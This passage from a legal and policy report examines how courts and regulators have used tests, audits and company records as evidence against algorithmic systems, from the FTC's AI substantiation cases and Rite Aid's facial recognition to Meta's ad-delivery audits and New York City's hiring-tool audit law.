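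The case relied on the undercover accounts, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, and in March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law. The jurors did not have to say how much weight they gave the accounts. To set the penalty, the judge told them to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because nobody properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. The undercover accounts could not supply that number. The state asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 monthly teenage users. The jury chose 37,500 users and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per user on each of two counts, for a total of $375 million, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

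Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. The claim required an interference with the rights of the public at large, and he could order changes only to address harm that was continuing or "highly probable". He ruled for the state on 6 August 2026. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he based his findings of fact on surveys, witnesses and Meta's own research instead of the decoys. According to a 2019 internal document, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke Meta's rules to its "People You May Know" feature.

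Some of the other figures covered more than Meta. One expert estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico had experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023, on any service. Another estimated that 1 in 10 young people aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media, which includes Meta's competitors. Biedscheid accepted that other companies shared the blame and required Meta to abate the nuisance only to the extent of its own contribution.

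A company's published figures can be unrepresentative too. Meta reports how common rule-breaking content is on its platforms, but an expert for the state testified that these reports reflected what Meta could detect rather than how common the problems were.

### Which claims need frequency

Whether a staged test is enough depends on what the plaintiff has to prove.

| Claim | Is one genuine instance enough? | Where frequency matters |
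|---|---|---|
| The company said its system never does something | Yes, to show that the statement was false | The size of a penalty |
| A landlord lied to a tester about a vacancy, as in *Havens* | Yes | Showing that the lie was part of a pattern |
| An AI model contains a copy of a protected work | Usually | Harm to the market for the work, which affects the fair-use defence in the US |
| A company contributed to copying by its users | No, if only the plaintiff obtained a copy | Showing that users copied and that the company had reason to know |
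| A system has a disparate impact | No | The claim is about a difference in rates |
| A platform is a public nuisance | No | Showing harm across the community |

Plaintiffs who need to show how often a result occurs will usually need the company's logs. If the company dismisses an outside test as unrepresentative, plaintiffs have a good argument for access, because the logs show what ordinary users received. Cen and colleagues describe companies resisting disclosure by arguing nearly the opposite, that a system's outputs or a general description of its method are enough evidence. A judge should be reluctant to let a company make both arguments in the same case.

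## Performance claims and failure to test

Some cases concern the testing itself. A company may have advertised an accuracy figure without good evidence, or used an error-prone system without checking how often it was wrong. Consumer protection law covers both, and a police force or prison service can breach public law through a similar omission. These cases don't require proof of a disparity between groups, so the parties can avoid disputes over whom to compare and how to estimate race. Chien and colleagues made this distinction when they sorted the fifteen enforcement actions they studied into two broad kinds, one about algorithms that allegedly used traits such as race or sex and the other about algorithms that performed badly or lacked safeguards.

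### Substantiation

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, but most states have similar statutes that their attorneys general, and often consumers, can enforce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone.

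A claim about a product's performance can be unlawful if it is false or if the company had no reasonable basis for it when it made the claim. The requirement to have that basis is called substantiation. The FTC (2024) told sellers of facial recognition that they need proof when they make a claim, and that "Testing after the fact isn't enough." A company that advertises 95% accuracy before running any tests has broken this rule even if a later test measures 96%.

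Since a 1972 case against Pfizer, the FTC has decided how much evidence a company needs for a claim by considering the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field consider enough. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, the seller must have at least that much. A figure such as "98.3%" implies that someone measured it under conditions like the customer's.

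The FTC would have to prove at trial that a claim lacked support, but it could do so by showing that the company had not tested the claim or had tested the wrong thing. That is much easier than the EEOC's task in *Kaplan*, where the agency had to validate its own measurement method.

### Four claims about AI products

The FTC has brought several cases of this kind over AI products, including those against Workado, IntelliVision and DoNotPay. Texas brought a similar case against Pieces Technologies. All four companies settled.

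| Company and product | Claim | Contrary test | Who ran it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98.3% accurate | At best 74.5% on non-academic text | The students who built the model | Evidence before any new claim, and notice to customers |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | "Zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth | A federal laboratory | Reliable testing before any new claim |
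| DoNotPay, legal chatbot | A substitute for a human lawyer | None | Nobody | $193,000, notice to customers, and evidence before any new claim |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records | Fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" in 100,000 | None published | Nobody named | An explanation of any advertised metric, or an independent audit |

Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use of its detector, which it marketed mainly to advertisers, students and other writers. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the company had neither built nor tested the model. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% accuracy figure came from their tests on academic text. Workado advertised the detector for marketing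 copy and for the output of other AI models, including Claude and Bard. The students' published results showed that it did worse on non-academic text.

The FTC made one of those results sound worse than it was. Its press release put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content at "just 53 percent", and an FTC official compared the product to a coin toss (FTC, April 2025). But in the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, which doesn't include its results on human writing. If that figure and the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would have cleared half. The advertised figure was still far too high, so correcting the error would not have justified Workado's claim, but a defendant at trial would have used the error against the FTC.

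The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes an order requiring Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. The company must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. The order lasts 20 years and includes no payment.

IntelliVision's software went into home security systems. The company submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST published the results, so evidence against the company's claims was available while it was still making them. IntelliVision also advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but it was not in the top 100 on one NIST measure, how often an algorithm fails to match two images of the same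 person. It had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the "millions of faces" it advertised.

The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* (2024) does not give the size of the differences between groups. That omission would be serious in a disparate-impact case, where the plaintiff must show that a gap is substantial. But IntelliVision had promised "zero" bias, so any difference too large to be due to chance would contradict that promise.

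The complaint does not define bias either. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the charge but did not accept that unbiased software must have equal error rates for every group. Bias might instead depend on the developers' intentions, or on how carefully they avoided artificial disparities. But IntelliVision had not explained what it meant by bias, so Ferguson thought it had to substantiate every reasonable meaning, including equal error rates. A seller can reduce this burden by advertising a specific result, such as the difference between men's and women's error rates in a named test.

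IntelliVision may now make claims about accuracy or bias only if it has "competent and reliable testing". The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024) defines this as testing that qualified people conduct objectively and that experts in the field generally accept as accurate. The definition resembles what Rule 702 requires of an expert witness. The company must also keep any information that contradicts its results, which would make it easier for the FTC to find out if the company had published only favourable results.

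The FTC was able to challenge DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot was "the world's first robot lawyer" without a test disproving it. The FTC alleged that the company had not checked whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to assess its work. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. In a suitable test, lawyers would have graded documents from the chatbot and from other lawyers without knowing which were which.

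Texas's settlement with Pieces in September 2024 concerned the company's advertised error rate for hallucinations, which are statements that an AI model makes up. At least four large Texas hospitals were using its software to summarise patients' conditions and treatment. The state attorney general's office alleged that the advertised rate was probably inaccurate, but published no rate of its own. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must either explain what any metric in its advertising means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim.

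A claimed error rate this low is reason for doubt even without a competing measurement. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Without seeing the software, a regulator could learn a good deal by asking how many summaries the company had checked and who had checked them.

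### Rite Aid's false matches

A company can violate Section 5 without advertising anything. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC used this test against Rite Aid, which had run facial recognition in hundreds of its pharmacies between 2012 and 2020.

Rite Aid's software compared camera images of visitors with a database of tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually without a confidence score. For most people in the database, Rite Aid instructed employees to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or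 asked its first vendor for test results. The vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification.

Rite Aid did not generally record whether alerts were correct, so the FTC looked for errors in the pattern of alerts. Most of its evidence came from December 2019 to July 2020:

- Employees recorded thousands of false matches.
- More than 5,000 alerts occurred over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the database.
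- More than 2,000 alerts came soon after an alert for the same person in a distant place, so that one individual could not plausibly have caused both.
- One person's entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days.

The nearly simultaneous alerts in distant places are especially good evidence because they reveal errors without anyone having to identify the customers. Distance alone is weaker evidence, since a shoplifter may travel between stores. Calculating an error rate would require the number of people scanned or the total number of alerts, which the figures don't include. But an unfairness claim requires substantial injury rather than a particular error rate, and the FTC alleged that employees had searched customers, ordered them out of stores and accused them of theft in front of their families.

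Rite Aid could have discovered the problem of false alerts by testing the software before launch, even if the software had looked accurate. Suppose stores scan 200,000 visitors a day, and the software correctly recognises all 40 who are in the database but wrongly matches 1 visitor in 1,000. It then sends 240 alerts, of which 200 are wrong. Employees who treat each alert as probably correct will confront five wrongly matched people for every person in the database.

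The FTC also presented evidence about race. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. The FTC stated more directly in its press release that false matches were more likely in those areas. The evidence compares neighbourhoods, not individuals, and poorer images in some stores could also explain the lower scores. The unfairness claim did not depend on this evidence, because the failure to test had exposed customers of every race to false accusations.

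Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

### What the settlements bind and how the FTC has changed

These settlements bind only the parties. The FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088, as of 2025, for each violation of a final order like Workado's, but other detector companies don't have to follow that order. Rite Aid's ban never applied to other retailers, and it no longer affects any pharmacy because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025. Companies can learn from these cases what the FTC considered unlawful at the time, but no court decided whether the agency was right.

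The agency has since reconsidered some of its earlier cases. In December 2024 it banned Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews. Ferguson, who had dissented, became chairman in January 2025 and later voted with the only other remaining commissioner to cancel the order. Inside Privacy dates the reversal to 22 December 2025 and describes it as the first FTC action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

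The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) also gives legal reasons. The original complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published a false one or that Rytr knew of such use. The commissioners thought the complaint therefore failed to show likely injury, and that it ignored legitimate uses such as drafting an honest review. That reasoning would not undo the Rite Aid case, in which the FTC alleged thousands of errors and described people harmed by them. But it suggests that the current FTC will want evidence of injury, not just possible misuse, before it calls an AI product unfair.

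The FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims and stop treating discrimination as an unfair practice under Section 5. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* dates the announcement to 7 August 2026. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* (2026) argues that Section 5 names no protected groups and contains no rule for justifying a disparity. It also criticises auditors' tools, calling the estimation of race from surnames and addresses "dodgy" and the four-fifths rule "suspect".

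The statement illustrates how little a settlement can prove about the law. In August 2024, the FTC's previous majority included an unfair-discrimination claim in a case against a car dealer that had agreed to settle. The next day it left the claim out of a nearly identical case against a dealer that intended to fight. Ferguson inferred that the majority did not want a court to examine the theory. No court has tested the statement's own reading of what Section 5 lets the FTC do either, although a federal court in Texas rejected a theory similar to the majority's in a 2023 case about another agency.

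The new policy keeps most of the approach in this section. A case like IntelliVision's could probably still go ahead, because the violation was a false or unsupported statement, and the differences between groups were only evidence against that statement. Ferguson had voted for that case, and the agency finalised the Workado order under his chairmanship. In August 2026 it also finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over claims about an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026). But a case that relied mainly on the kind of racial evidence used against Rite Aid would now be unlikely.

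The FTC has also proposed a policy on the accuracy of AI systems, with comments due by 31 July 2026. The proposal mainly concerns companies that secretly alter their systems' answers for ideological reasons, which the FTC thinks could deceive consumers who expect objectivity. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, ordinary mistakes would not violate Section 5 under the proposal, but overstating how rarely a system makes them could. Texas challenged a claim of this kind in the Pieces case, and the same reasoning could apply to AI developers' statements about safety.

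These priorities could change again. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the FTC has only two members, both Republicans, and that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents may remove commissioners over policy differences. A future president could therefore replace the commissioners and revive the abandoned theories faster than before, though the FTC would still need to persuade a court.

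### Police and prison authorities' duty to check

Courts in England and Canada have ruled after full argument, as settlements cannot, that a public body broke the law by failing to check its software. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. Cameras had scanned crowds in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arms fair in March 2018, when he was present.

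British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination in their work. The lower court had rejected Bridges's claim under this duty, partly because he had no firm evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal held that this misunderstood the duty, which concerns the process an authority follows as well as its results. The force had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex, and it had never done so, either directly or through independent verification.

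The force had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 124 of the 188 for men (66%) were false, as were 84 of the 102 for women (82%). The force suggested that many of the false alerts for women came from two people on the watchlist whose faces resembled many others. The Court of Appeal explained that the review covered the wrong people, because it included only those who had triggered alerts. The system deleted everyone else's data, so nobody knew how many men and women the cameras had scanned.

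The result could reverse depending on how many men and women the cameras scanned, which is missing. If they scanned 50,000 of each, they wrongly flagged about 0.25% of the men and 0.17% of the women, so an innocent man was more likely to be stopped. If they scanned 70,000 men and 30,000 women, the rates were about 0.18% and 0.28%, and the risk was higher for women. An auditor needs to count everyone scanned in each group, including the people the system didn't flag.

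The supplier had kept the details of its training data confidential. The Court of Appeal accepted that it might have commercial reasons for this, but held that they did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty. A public body may therefore need to require test results in the contract or choose another supplier, whereas Rite Aid had accepted a vendor's disclaimer.

Bridges won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, on this ground and two privacy grounds, but the ruling did not ban the technology. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. It reported in 2023 that differences in false matches by race and sex were not statistically significant at the match threshold the forces used, but that the software produced significantly more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds. A finding of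 no significant difference therefore supports the software only at the setting tested.

The Supreme Court of Canada had reached a similar result two years earlier in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service had known of concerns about their accuracy for Indigenous inmates since 2000 but had not done research to resolve them.

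A Canadian statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results for Indigenous inmates. The Supreme Court held that he did not need to prove this. It found that the service had broken the statute by continuing to rely on the tools for years without checking them. The service would have to do the research and, depending on the results, change the tools or stop using them. Two of the nine judges disagreed because they read the statute as a duty to keep accurate records, and thought this duty did not cover the tools themselves.

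Ewert lost his constitutional claims on the same evidence. The missing validation showed that the service had not checked its tools, but nothing showed that they overestimated the risk that Indigenous inmates posed, so he could not prove discrimination. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court knew that nobody had validated a risk score on the state's population, but it required only a warning to judges.

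Neither duty applies to a private landlord or employer, and neither court specified how good a test must be. An authority might satisfy its duty with a modest study, even if a better one would have found a bias. The remedy was a declaration, which requires the authority to correct its process but does not establish whether a particular alert or risk score was wrong.

### Missing tests as evidence in California

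California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated hiring and employment decisions that took effect on 1 October 2025. Under these rules, evidence of anti-bias testing, "or the lack of evidence", is relevant to an ordinary discrimination claim against a private employer and to the employer's defence. So are the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them.

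The rules do not require an audit, and an employer that ran one can still lose. A lack of testing does not prove discrimination, so a rejected applicant has to establish intent or a disparate impact. But once the applicant has some evidence of either, they can argue that a careful employer would have looked for the problem. An employer that tested last year's version of a tool in one office could be asked why it had not tested the current version elsewhere. The rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which would help an auditor reconstruct the results.

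A company that keeps its bias tests privileged, as Workday did, puts that privilege at risk if it uses a favourable test in its defence. If it offers no test, the applicant may point to the lack of evidence under these rules. California's evidence code forbids a jury to infer anything from a party's use of a privilege, so an employer could argue that its silence should not count against it. The rules do not specify how a court should distinguish an employer that tested in confidence from one that never tested. A company could avoid the problem by running one set of tests for its lawyers and another that it is prepared to disclose.

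## Audits that regulators make or order

Agencies can analyse a company's records themselves, rely on an outsider's experiment, make testing a condition of a settlement, or enforce a statute that requires audits. The resulting evidence varies greatly in quality.

| Source of the audit | Example | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own analysis | Apple Card lending, New York | The bank's records of applications | Outsiders cannot repeat it |
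| Outsider's experiment | Meta's job advertisements, the Netherlands and France | Advertisements a campaign group bought | It cannot show how the system produced the gap |
| Settlement | Meta's housing advertisements, United States | Meta's records, checked by a reviewer | The parties negotiate the standard |
| Statute | Hiring tools, New York City | Records from employers or vendors, or invented data | Employers decide whether the law covers them |

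### The Apple Card investigation

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property jointly. An Apple co-founder described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days.

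New York's financial regulator reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) names the technique as regression analysis but does not print the equation. A simple version for credit limits would be:

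credit limit = a + b × (1 if the applicant is a woman, 0 if not) + c × credit score + d × income + …

The analyst estimates each letter from the data. The value of b is the average difference in limits between women and men with the same score, income and other listed characteristics. The regulator found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also found no policy of judging women by a different standard.

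The complaints and the audit differed partly because the couples thought shared finances entitled them to equal terms, but the bank assessed each spouse's own credit history. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. The Apple Card did not allow authorised users, people who can spend on someone else's account, so a spouse who wanted to use the card had to apply separately.

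Public complaints are also a biased sample. Suppose 10,000 couples apply and 1% of them receive credit limits that differ twentyfold, with the wife getting the higher limit as often as the husband. The system favours neither sex, but 50 wives could report a limit one-twentieth of their husband's. Complaints of discrimination against women would rarely mention the 50 couples in which the wife got the higher limit.

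The regression has a weakness too, because it can miss a disparity caused by the factors it holds constant. Suppose a bank sets a limit of $10,000 for applicants with a mortgage in their own name and $5,000 for everyone else, and 60% of men but only 40% of women have such a mortgage. Men's limits average $8,000 and women's $7,000, yet a regression that controls for mortgages finds no gap. That result is good evidence that the bank did not treat sex itself as a factor, but in a disparate-impact case the bank would still have to justify relying on mortgages.

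The regulator reported no disparate-impact violation either, but its report does not list the variables it controlled for, the size of any remaining gap, or how its analysts identified applicants' sex. Without these details, readers cannot judge how far the analysis answered the mortgage problem. The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. It also described how Goldman Sachs had tried an alternative, reconsidering some rejected applicants using their history of buying Apple devices. The bank dropped it after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

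### Job advertisements in the Netherlands and France

In 2022 and 2023, Global Witness, a campaign group based in England with no access to Meta's records, placed Facebook advertisements for real jobs in several countries and recorded who saw them. Facebook showed receptionist vacancies to women 97% of the time and mechanic vacancies to men 96% of the time, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice by the complainants' law firm. The pooled results were less extreme, with men making up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs and women 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female ones, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

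Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between the audiences for the receptionist and mechanic advertisements. Even if only 50 people had seen each one, the difference would exceed nine standard deviations. Having more women than men online could not explain it either, since that would have raised women's share of both audiences. One likely reason is that the algorithm learns from what users click, but the experiment could not establish the cause.

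Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Under European equal-treatment law, the complainant must establish facts from which discrimination can be presumed, and the other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. On 18 February 2025 the Institute held that the experiments had raised this presumption and that Meta's Irish subsidiary had not rebutted it. According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs but did not refute the concern that using it could promote stereotyping.

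The Institute found indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. It also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps to neutralise it, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*. The police in *Bridges* had a similar duty to check their software only because they were a public body, whereas the Institute applied its duty to a private company that offered a service.

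An American plaintiff with the same experiment would have to persuade the court that the algorithm caused the disparity before the company had to justify it. In the Dutch case, Meta, which held the records, had to explain the disparity. The two groups also did not have to find a woman who had missed a particular vacancy. A similar requirement defeated Neuhtah Opiotennione's suit over housing advertisements.

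Meta said in its public reply, which MediaLaws quotes, "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender." That answers an accusation about advertisers' choices, but the experiments concerned what Meta's own system did after an advertiser had made those choices.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the watchdog found indirect sex discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed and was "assessing our options", according to the fuller LexisNexis version of the story.

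Neither ruling is legally binding, and neither body can fine Meta. A jobseeker or campaign group could cite the rulings in court, where Meta could contest the experiments again. The rulings are still useful to auditors because two public bodies accepted that a test any advertiser could run was enough to require an answer from Meta.

### Meta's targets for housing advertisements

The US Justice Department filed its complaint against Meta and the settlement on the same day in June 2022, so no court weighed its evidence. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets for the system Meta was building. The targets compare an advertisement's eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria, with its actual audience, the users who were shown it. For sex, the measure amounts to:

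gap = difference between women's share of the actual audience and women's share of the eligible audience

By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap between the sex makeup of the eligible and actual audiences to 10 percentage points or less for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 58% of the actual one, for example, the gap is 8 points. For race and ethnicity, which Meta estimates, the target was 81.0% of advertisements. Meta reports its results every four months, and Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, verifies them. Guidehouse's published reports confirmed that Meta was meeting the targets.

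Those targets leave considerable room for disparity. Nearly one in twelve covered advertisements may exceed the limit for sex by any amount. Two advertisements with the same eligible audience could have actual audiences that are 40% and 60% women, and both would comply. The education experiment behind the Equal Rights Center's suit found smaller gaps between paired colleges. Meta's compliance with the agreement therefore does not rule out an unlawful disparate impact in its advertising.

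Imana, Korolova and colleagues tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They found that the system reduced the gaps, but that advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so a given budget reached fewer people. They also pointed out that the settlement counts how many times Meta shows an advertisement rather than how many individuals see it, so Meta could meet the target by showing it repeatedly to the same few women.

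The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or let a reviewer check its figures.

### Earnest's lending models

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a different remedy, a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest over allegations that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general alleged disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. As in the mortgage example, an analyst who controlled for that rate would have missed much of the alleged disparity. Earnest also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

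Earnest agreed to set up written policies and internal controls for its models, test the models for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. Unlike Meta's settlement, Earnest's sets no published limit on disparity. A duty to test can adapt when a lender changes its model in a way that might make a fixed target obsolete. But outsiders, who could compare Meta's figures with its published limit, have no comparable way to judge Earnest's compliance.

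### New York City's audit requirement

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, even if no one has complained about the employer. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

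Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

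For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in autumn 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. Their searches and later checks found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have published their audits where the students did not find them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." Nobody can calculate the share of employers that disobey the law without knowing which employers it covers. When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them.

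Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but employers have a reason to withhold bad results. A discrimination suit built on a published audit could cost far more than the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions and may have stopped using the tool.

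### The quality of the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's lower figure, which was a share of individual ratios rather than of audits. If nine ratios in 386 are low, a report with 30 ratios has about an even chance of containing at least one low ratio. The 53% figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate, since some of the low ratios may come from small groups.

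Missing information about applicants is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a group's selection rate:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the most-selected group's rate is 55%. The reported impact ratio is 0.91. If the race of another 50 applicants is unknown, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21. When the researchers assumed the worst case, that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question and was rejected, 70% of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the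 same demographic mix as the known ones.

Some audits did not measure the tool's effect on real applicants. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every large group nearly the same result, whatever the tool does.

Audits of real records can also miss how an employer uses a tool. For tools that score candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.33. Employers may also rely on records pooled from other companies that use the same tool, and a reader often cannot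 tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the audit.

A rejected applicant could still use a low ratio to support a complaint or a request for better data. A high ratio would only weakly support the employer's defence unless the auditor had used the employer's own records, tested its actual cut-off and accounted for unknown applicants.

### Checking the audits

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in a December 2025 review of the first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department had identified one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or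 consulted the city's technology office.

The department relied on complaints, but few of them could reach it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. Job applicants are also unlikely to know that an employer should have published an audit. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

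Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, who led the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau when it brought the Rite Aid case, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes increased funding and staffing and advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. The forecast is about the department's work as a whole, not just hiring tools.

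### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have become less likely to order audits of this kind. After President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, agencies cut back such enforcement first in federal funding, then in lending and housing. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts.

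The administration argues that groups can have different outcomes without anyone discriminating, and that fear of liability leads companies to balance their results by race. For lending, the consumer bureau adds that the Act lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in employment and housing cases. Defenders of disparate impact reply that intent is hard to prove, especially when software makes the decision, and that a company can keep a practice that causes a disparity if it can adequately justify the practice and no less discriminatory alternative would work.

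New York City's experience does not settle that argument, because its law requires employers to measure disparities but not to reduce them, and the published audits cannot show whether employers changed their hiring. The administration's concern is more plausible for Meta's settlement, which required the company to bring the racial mix of its audiences close to a benchmark.

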